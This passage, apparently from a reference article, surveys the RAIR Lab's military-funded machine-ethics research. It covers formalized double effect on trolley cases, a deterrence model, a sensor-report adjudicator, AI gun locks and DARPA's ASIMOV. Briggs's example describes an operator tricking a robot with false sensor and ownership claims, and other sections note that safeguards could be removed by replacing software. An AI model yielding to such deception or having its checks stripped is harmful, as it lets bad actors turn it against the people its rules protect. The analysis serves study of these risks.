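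The military story is the weaker argument for the proposal. A check in the operating system is harder to remove than one above it, but a thief who has the robot might replace the whole operating system, and the researchers did not explain how to prevent that. They acknowledged a more immediate obstacle, the lab's lack of access to healthcare or military robots at that level. The ethical stack did not meet their own requirement either, because DIARC consulted it only in some situations. They considered it satisfactory for near-term military use until somebody gave them control of the operating system. In 2018 the lab published a longer treatment, "Ethical Operating Systems", which is in the RAIR Lab's publication list (2022).

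### Automating the doctrine of double effect

A robot also needs a way to choose when every option does some harm. The RAIR Lab built a simulation in which a robot that must help all injured soldiers meets two of them but has only one medical kit. Researchers elsewhere had shown that a robot with very simple ethics could dither between two people in danger and save neither. The lab's robot recognizes the dilemma and looks for a way around it, such as dividing the kit, and makes itself choose if it finds none.

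The 2017 paper on double effect gave the lab a more principled answer to some dilemmas. The doctrine of double effect permits certain actions that have both good and bad effects. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's formalization, an agent *a* considers an action α at time *t*. Good effects have positive values and bad effects have negative ones, and the good must outweigh the bad by a margin γ.

They tested it on two trolley problems. In both, a runaway trolley is heading toward two people who cannot move in time. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the second, there is no switch, but the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a third person in front of it, which will kill that person.

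| Condition | In outline | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The action is not forbidden | No proof that *a* ought not to do α | Met | Met |
| 2. Good outweighs bad by a set margin | Total value of the effects > γ | Met | Met |
| 3a. The agent intends a good effect | Proof of I(a, t, good effect) | Met | Met |
| 3b. The agent intends no bad effect | No proof of I(a, t, bad effect) | Met | Met |
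| 4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones | Proof that the bad effect does not bring about the good one | Met | Not met |
| 5. The agent would rather not have to act | Left for future work | Not checked | Not checked |

The theory forbids neither switching nor pushing, so both pass the first condition. For the second, each death has a value of −1 and γ is 0.5. Saving two people while one dies is a net gain of 1 if each death counts once. The third condition depends on the agent's obligation to save the two people, which the researchers wrote into the theory. The agent knows its situation and believes it has this obligation, so by DCEC's rule for duties it intends that the two survive. There is no proof that it intends the third person's death.

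The two cases differ on the fourth condition. To test it, the software deletes every formula that mentions the third person and checks whether the good effect still follows. In the first case, switching the trolley still saves the two, so the death is a side effect. In the second, nothing is left to stop the trolley, so the death is a means of saving them, and the doctrine forbids pushing.

This test also gives the same result when someone uses the familiar evasion of claiming to intend only that the person's body stops the trolley, and not that the person dies, because the software removes the whole person and not just the death. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conceded that the definition is imperfect and gives less intuitive results when the two effects involve the same objects.

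The theories for the two cases contained 39 and 38 formulas. Simulating the trolley's movement took between 0.59 and 1.12 seconds per run. ShadowProver then checked conditions 1, 3a and 3b for both cases in a total of 0.57 seconds, and condition 4 in 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 seconds for the push. These checks were fast, but the theories were tiny compared with the millions of formulas the lab had allowed for in 2006.

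Conditions 1 and 3b are also weaker than the 2006 method, which required a proof that an action was permissible, so that a gap in the code would stop the robot. These two conditions require only the absence of a proof of a prohibition or a bad intention, so an action can pass because somebody forgot to write down the prohibition.

Later papers extended the doctrine. Condition 4 would forbid the agent from throwing itself in front of the trolley, because its own death would be the means of saving the others. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler describe a revised version that makes an exception when the agent knows that only it will be harmed. The lab also published work on a "doctrine of triple effect" in 2018.

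### What the doctrine needs, and its use in war

People must supply the method's hardest inputs, which are the values of outcomes, the prohibitions and the facts. The 2017 version cannot represent uncertainty about any of them. *Strength Factors*, from the same year, proposed five grades of belief, from "acceptable" to "certain", but was presented as work in progress.

The checker must also know what the robot intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagined two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One car has learned to like killing dogs, so its action fails the test even though the other car does the same thing. The researchers proposed that their software could check machines of any design, including neural networks, if the machine reveals its intentions and prohibitions. They ruled out checking a machine that reveals only its actions, because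 the checker would have to ask the machine what it intends and trust the answer.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord gave two reasons for choosing this doctrine. Experiments had found that people's judgments about trolley cases largely follow it, and it is central to many legal systems, where crimes generally require a guilty intention. The first reason fits the Navy's interest in commonsense moral judgment. However, they acknowledged that Malle's group had found that people judge a dilemma differently when a robot is the one acting, which weakens this reason.

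The doctrine also underlies much thinking about civilian deaths in war. Philosophers often compare a pilot who bombs an arms factory, knowing that some civilians nearby will die, with one who bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale. Many accept the first and condemn the second, even if the same number of people die. The lab's fourth condition would separate them in the same way, because the first pilot would still destroy the factory if no civilians were there, while the second would achieve nothing.

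The laws of war similarly prohibit attacks aimed at civilians, and also attacks on military targets if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. But the law sets no numerical ratio between civilian lives and military advantage, and the lab's second condition cannot be applied without one. Somebody would have to choose the ratio, and a proof that an attack was permissible would depend on that choice. The 2017 paper contains no military case, so the lab did not have to address this problem.

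### Sponsors, examples and demonstrations

| Work | Sponsor named | Example | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenge-resisting robot, 2014 | ONR | Military | Physical robots |
| Two soldiers, one medical kit | ONR | Military medicine | Simulation |
| Operating-system proposal, 2015 | ONR and AFOSR | Hospital; stolen NATO robot | Computer proof of the hospital case |
| Double effect, 2017 | ONR | Civilian | Simulation |
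| ShadowProver's procedure, 2019 | None | No scenario | Software |

*Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2018), a paper on virtue ethics by Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and two colleagues, acknowledges ONR support for work on morally competent robots and AFOSR support for logicist AI. The Air Force was thus funding related work on logic at the same time, and the acknowledgments do not separate what each sponsor paid for.

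The most technically developed result, on double effect, uses a civilian example, and the demonstration on physical robots uses a military one. Bringsjord sometimes connected the work to military uses afterwards. He had come to agree with his former adviser Chisholm that "forbidden", "neutral" and "obligatory" are too few categories for ethics, and he added others for acts that go beyond duty, up to heroic ones. He and Giancola wrote in a note on their slides that part of the enlarged scale "may be most relevant to military missions".

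The lab used physical robots in one other test, which examined a limited kind of self-awareness. The experimenters told three robots that two of them had received a "dumbing pill", which prevents speech, and that the third had received a placebo. When asked which it had received, the robot that could still talk answered that it did not know. It then registered that it had spoken and proved in DCEC that it must have received the placebo.

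The Tufts HRI Lab had promised that the Navy project would end with demanding demonstrations of robots acting ethically as conditions changed and goals conflicted. Rensselaer's published demonstrations are much smaller, and the researchers do not report that any armed service or hospital has used the software.

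## Air Force grants and later defense-funded work, up to 2026

Both the Navy and the Air Force funded the logic (DCEC) and the theorem prover (ShadowProver) behind this work. According to the RAIR Lab's undated project page, *Great Computational Intelligence*, both tools came out of a project of that name funded by AFOSR, the Air Force's office for basic research. The lab relied on them in its Navy-funded work on revenge and double effect, so those results cannot be attributed cleanly to one sponsor.

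### The Air Force's interest in logic

The project belonged to an AFOSR program called Computational Cognition and Machine Intelligence, run by program officer James Lawton. AFOSR wanted machines that perform well in the "complex, uncertain, adversarial, and highly dynamic environments" that the Air Force faces. These machines would have to cope with errors in their knowledge, limited sensors, system faults and hostile action. The program covered models of human and animal thought, teams of people and machines, and machine intelligence more generally. In the machine intelligence area, AFOSR welcomed systems able to "reason with complex formal logic" and excluded deep learning and other statistical methods.

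These terms suited the RAIR Lab. The program's stated aims did not include ethics, so the Air Force had a reason to fund the lab's work on logic whether or not anyone applied it to morality.

The project had begun by 2014, when the lab published a model of nuclear deterrence that it counts among the project's results. It was still running in October 2020. AFOSR's *CCMI Program Review 2020 Presentations* (2020) includes a talk by Bringsjord titled "Great Computational Intelligence, Mature and Further Applied", which suggests a later phase of the same project.

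AFOSR award FA9550-17-1-0191 may belong to that phase. Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues thanked AFOSR for "longstanding support" of automated reasoning, planning and logic-based learning under this award in *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (2024). The "17" stands for fiscal year 2017, so the grant came too late to pay for the deterrence model. The acknowledgment does not link the award to the project by name, and neither it nor the project page gives an amount.

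Some of the project's results have little to do with robots or war. The lab reports a complete, computer-generated proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic has arithmetical statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The next goals were the Gödel-Rosser theorem, which reaches the same conclusion from a weaker assumption than Gödel's original proof needed, and Gödel's speed-up theorem, which concerns how much shorter some proofs become in a stronger system. The lab also modeled how children reason in tasks like those the psychologist Jean Piaget devised.

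### A model of nuclear deterrence

The deterrence model is much closer to a defense agency's concerns. *Nuclear deterrence and the logic of deliberative mindreading* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2014) models four idealized agents that represent the United States, Israel, Iran and Russia. "Mindreading" means predicting what others will do based on their beliefs. If Smith believes that you believe there is a deadly snake in a box, Smith can predict that you will leave the lid on. Smith's belief about your belief is second-order. Nuclear strategy can involve fifth-order beliefs. In DCEC's notation, a third-order belief might be written B(iran, t, B(us, t, B(israel, t, φ))), meaning that Iran believes that the United States believes that Israel believes φ.

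The researchers write the initial situation as a set of formulas, Γ, and a possible outcome as a formula, φ, and predict the outcome if φ is provable from Γ. They built four models of increasing detail. In the first two, a user can change only the values of certain parameters, and the agents do not reason about one another's beliefs. The third adds the logic that makes such reasoning possible.

The researchers then sketched a proof, based on suppositions they considered reasonable, that severe American economic sanctions would not deter Iran from working toward the capability for a massive first strike on Israel. In one scenario with five points in time, deterrence fails whatever the United States does, because Iran has irrational beliefs.

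Policymakers can use such a proof to see exactly which assumptions lead to a conclusion, but it does not establish that Iran's leaders hold the beliefs in question, which is the point intelligence analysts would be most likely to dispute. Bringsjord and colleagues also considered the computational objection that the logic is too expressive for any program to settle every question of provability in it. A prover may still succeed in particular cases, but failure to find a proof would not always mean that the outcome cannot be proved.

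The researchers wanted to help American defense and intelligence officials, and the civilians they work with, examine possible futures. They thanked both AFOSR and the John Templeton Foundation, so even this strategic work had some private funding.

### When the robot has the wrong facts

The lab's 2006 method did not specify how a robot would learn the facts it reasons from. Gordon Briggs examined this gap in his 2012 paper *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*. He worked at Tufts in the laboratory of Matthias Scheutz, who later led the Navy project. Briggs supposed that engineers already had a perfect ethical reasoner. The robot would still have to turn what it perceives into statements such as "that soldier is surrendering", and if it got those wrong, it could act wrongly.

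Briggs illustrated the problem with one trivial rule: the robot must not knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to somebody else. A dishonest operator can get around the rule in several ways:

- The operator tells the robot to go straight ahead. The robot does not infer that it will hit the red tower.
- Once engineers have fixed that fault, the operator claims that the robot's sensor is broken and that the tower is really green.
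- Once the robot trusts its own sensors, the operator claims that the owner has given the tower away.

Briggs then imagined a robot that stops believing its operator after any unethical command. This defeats the tricks but makes the robot useless to an honest person who has forgotten which tower is which. Briggs concluded that an ethical robot must be able to work out the relevant consequences of its actions and what the people around it believe and intend. Briggs thought both abilities were possible in principle, though perhaps far off.

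Briggs counted the 2006 method among those that assume the robot already has the relevant facts. The proof therefore guarantees only that the robot reasons correctly from the facts it is given. That is still useful, because a robot with accurate facts can draw the wrong conclusions from them.

### Judging conflicting reports

The lab took up part of this problem in 2021. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) described an "adjudicator", a program that receives conflicting reports from other machines and recommends a decision to humans.

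In their example, a NATO squad has intelligence that terrorists are using an old hospital building to prepare an attack on civilians. The squad must decide whether to destroy the building, which may have civilians inside. The adjudicator applies the doctrine of double effect. The researchers treated every condition as settled except the second, which requires the good effects to outweigh the bad by a set margin. They counted this condition as met only if people planning an attack were in the building and no civilians were.

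Unlike the lab's 2017 paper on double effect, this one includes a military case. In it, a single civilian is enough to rule out the attack, which is stricter than the laws of war require and avoids the difficult question of how many civilian deaths a military gain can justify.

The adjudicator grades its belief in a statement on four levels:

1. At least one other agent believes the statement.
2. Believing it is more reasonable than withholding judgment.
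3. Believing it is more reasonable than believing the opposite.
4. Every agent believes it.

Other things being equal, one position is more reasonable than another if more agents hold it. The reports arrive in this order:

| Source | Report | Second condition met? | Adjudicator's belief that it is not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude drone | Nobody is inside | No | Level 3 |
| Low-altitude drone, faulty | Someone is both inside and not inside | No view | Level 2 |
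| Wall-penetrating radar | Two people are assembling a weapon | Yes | Level 1 |
| Low-altitude drone, repaired | The two are civilians, and the "weapon" is a car engine | No | Level 3 |

The adjudicator ends with a level 3 belief that the condition is not met, so it cannot approve the attack. ShadowProver took 2.9 to 3.8 seconds to process each report.

The verdict is right, but partly by luck. The high-altitude drone wrongly reported that the building was empty, and its report still counts toward the majority against the attack. Without it, the repaired drone and the radar would be tied. A simple count does not quite reproduce the published levels either. After the second report, no agent had claimed that the condition was met, so the belief should not have stopped at level 2. Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that their adjudicator weighs the arguments behind each report. But the levels they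 defined depend on how many agents hold each view, so several machines with the same fault could outvote one that works.

ONR was interested partly in a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that no method of combining individuals' rankings into a group ranking can meet a few reasonable conditions unless one individual dictates the result. The researchers thanked ONR for supporting their efforts to overcome this and similar results. They argued that the theorem does not apply to their system, because the machines report facts and arguments as well as preferences. They accepted that the adjudicator has a dictator's power, but preferred to call it a "philosopher king".

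They also anticipated Briggs's type of objection, imagining a critic who calls perception the method's "Achilles heel". They replied that their kind of AI begins its work only after other software has turned sensor data into formulas. They admitted that they "took liberties" in assuming good perception, a subject outside their expertise. They also thought robots' perception was so poor that the threat of "killer robots" did not yet need to be taken too seriously. However, poor perception does not remove the threat, since a military could still deploy a robot that perceives badly.

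### Fog, dust and testimony

A Defense Department equipment grant gave the RAIR Lab a physical robot for studying perception. The lab won the grant under the Defense University Research Instrumentation Program (DURIP) for a proposal called "Cognitive Robot Manipulation by Visual Question-Answering for Advanced Micro-Environments". The grant is probably AFOSR award FA9550-21-1-0185, which Bringsjord and colleagues credited in 2024 with bringing the robot PERI.2 "to physical life". PERI.2 has mechanical hands and three cameras.

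The lab planned for PERI.2 to progress through school grade by grade, starting with a children's puzzle called Meta-Forms. The player places nine colored shapes on a three-by-three board by following picture clues. One clue shows that the blue square belongs at location 1, 2, 4 or 5. PERI.2 proved that the square belongs at location 4, because other pieces fill the other three, and put it there. The researchers then used a fog machine to hide three of the clues. PERI.2 could no longer find a proof, so it did not place the piece.

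Stopping is a safe way to fail at a puzzle, but a robot medic that stops in the fog might let a patient die. Fog is also an easier problem than the one Briggs described, because it takes facts away, while Briggs's operator supplies false ones.

The 2024 paper also reuses the suspicious building scenario, this time in a simulated grid world with a device that may be a bomb. The sensing machines now run on ARCADIA, a computational model of human attention and perception whose chief architect is Paul Bello, the former ONR program officer. When the high-altitude drone sees only a wall, the adjudicator stays neutral and does not conclude that the building is empty. A dust storm then blocks the low-altitude drone's camera, and the adjudicator remains neutral. Radar finds two men around the device, which makes a threat "more likely than not". When the dust clears, the drone sees that the device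 is a car engine, and the adjudicator decides that a threat is unlikely.

This improves on the 2021 version. A sensor that detects nothing no longer counts as evidence that nothing is there, and the camera's report takes priority over the radar's instead of just being counted alongside it. But people wrote the rules that rank the sensors. Special tiles in the grid represented the men, the device and the dust, so the simulation did not test whether a machine could recognize a car engine in a real video.

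Neither version includes a source that lies. A 2022 paper by Brandon Rozek, Giancola, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu may come closer, since its title describes a framework for "testimony-infused" reasoning in ethically charged scenarios. The RAIR Lab's listing gives a file name that refers to a "Kabul case" but does not identify the event. The US drone strike of August 29, 2021, which killed ten civilians, would fit the subject well, and the bombing at Kabul's airport three days earlier might too.

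The lab has answered part of Briggs's objection with software that can withhold judgment, revise a belief and prefer a better sensor. But the published drone and radar scenarios do not test the software against deliberate deception or unforeseen consequences of its own actions.

### Locking guns against mass shooters

The lab also based a civilian proposal about weapons on the same logic. In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) proposed AI that locks a gun when firing it would be unethical. They imagined how it might have prevented the mass shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. The AI would recognize in the parking lot that the attacker had no legitimate use for the rifle, such as self-defense. It would then disable the rifle and alert the police. The police would also carry AI-guarded guns, which would still fire if the attacker continued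 with a knife.

The researchers ran two simulations on an ordinary laptop. In the first, ShadowProver proved in less than a second that the AI must lock the attacker's gun. In the second, ShadowProver took three seconds to prove that the AI must not lock a gun when shooting the attacker would save four law enforcement officers.

For the first proof, the researchers reasoned that killing is wrong because it cuts off a person's chance of reaching any future goals. They defined in DCEC what it means to knowingly prevent another person from achieving a goal, and forbade doing so unless the doctrine of double effect permits an exception. Taken literally, this rule is too broad, because locking the gun also prevents the attacker from achieving a goal. A working system would need a narrower rule or a reliable way to prove the exception. The design is cautious in that once the AI has proved that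 a shooting is forbidden, the gun stays locked unless the AI can also prove that an exception applies.

Bringsjord and colleagues considered two practical objections. The first was that some manufacturers would leave the AI out of their guns. The researchers suggested that AI elsewhere in a city full of sensors could spot armed attackers on their way. The second was that hackers might remove the AI, so the researchers proposed building it into the hardware. A greater difficulty is that the AI must know what the person holding the gun intends. Briggs had identified this as one of the missing abilities, and the speed of the proofs does not affect it.

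The acknowledgments suggest that, roughly, ONR funded the moral application and AFOSR funded much of the underlying technology. The researchers thanked ONR for a grant on morally competent robots, which they described as lasting six years, and AFOSR for supporting work on expressive logics and automated reasoners. The work resulted in a proposal for domestic gun safety, which was not among either sponsor's published aims.

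### Defense grants in the 2020s

By 2024 the lab's defense support had shifted toward perception. The acknowledgments in that year's paper cover three awards:

| Award | Sponsor | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FA9550-17-1-0191 | AFOSR | Automated reasoning, planning and logic-based learning |
| FA9550-21-1-0185 | AFOSR, through DURIP | The robot PERI.2 |
| N00014-22-1-2201 | ONR | "Meta-cognitively perceptive" artificial agents |

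The researchers did not state the value of any of these awards or when they end. AFOSR's program description mentions projects lasting three to five years. On that schedule, the 2017 grant would have ended by about 2022 without an extension, while an ONR grant of similar length from 2022 could last until 2027. It is unclear whether any of the three awards is still active in late 2026.

The ONR grant brought the lab together with the researchers behind ARCADIA, renewing an old connection. According to the RAIR Lab's *Current Members*, Bello earned a doctorate there in 2005 and now heads a section at the Naval Research Laboratory. Micah Clark, another author of the 2024 paper, earned one in 2010. The lab's 2021 paper on conflicting reports thanked both men in connection with ONR's support.

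The lab has lost some of the people who built its software. Govindarajulu, the main developer of ShadowProver, now works at Meta, and Giancola, who led development of the adjudicator, works at Charles River Analytics. The lab's undated list of current members has five names: Bringsjord, an assistant director, two doctoral students and an associate director of robotics research whose interests include large language models.

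### The 2023 directive and ASIMOV

Defense policy on autonomous weapons has changed less than the technology. The Defense Department's revised Directive 3000.09, issued on January 25, 2023, keeps the requirement for appropriate human judgment over the use of force and still allows senior officials to approve weapons that fall outside the ordinary process. It adds that weapons using AI must be consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI, but it does not require a weapon to reason about ethics. It also creates a working group to support the senior reviewers.

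DARPA has since started a program called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) to measure how well autonomous weapons could meet ethical standards. According to The New Republic, DARPA allotted it $5 million in its 2024 budget request, with $22 million to follow in 2025. By comparison, the Navy's project on morally competent robots was worth $7.5 million over five years. DARPA divided the ASIMOV work into small awards, whose recipients included the weapons manufacturers RTX and Lockheed Martin. A philosopher from a rejected team complained that DARPA was paying Raytheon, now part of RTX, to work out the ethics of weapons it would make itself.

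The RAIR Lab tries to build a machine that proves its actions are permissible, while ASIMOV is meant to produce benchmarks for judging any autonomous system. Its contractors are to generate many variations of military scenarios, with increasing ethical difficulty, and use as their standard the department's principles, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

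Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for limits on military robots, doubted that ethics can be learned by repetition, as chess can, because ethics "isn't quantitative". Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, thought the program was justified because a firmer answer on whether a computer can capture ethics would be worth having, though she did not claim that DARPA believes one can. Work had only just begun when she spoke, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and it is unclear what the contractors have produced since.
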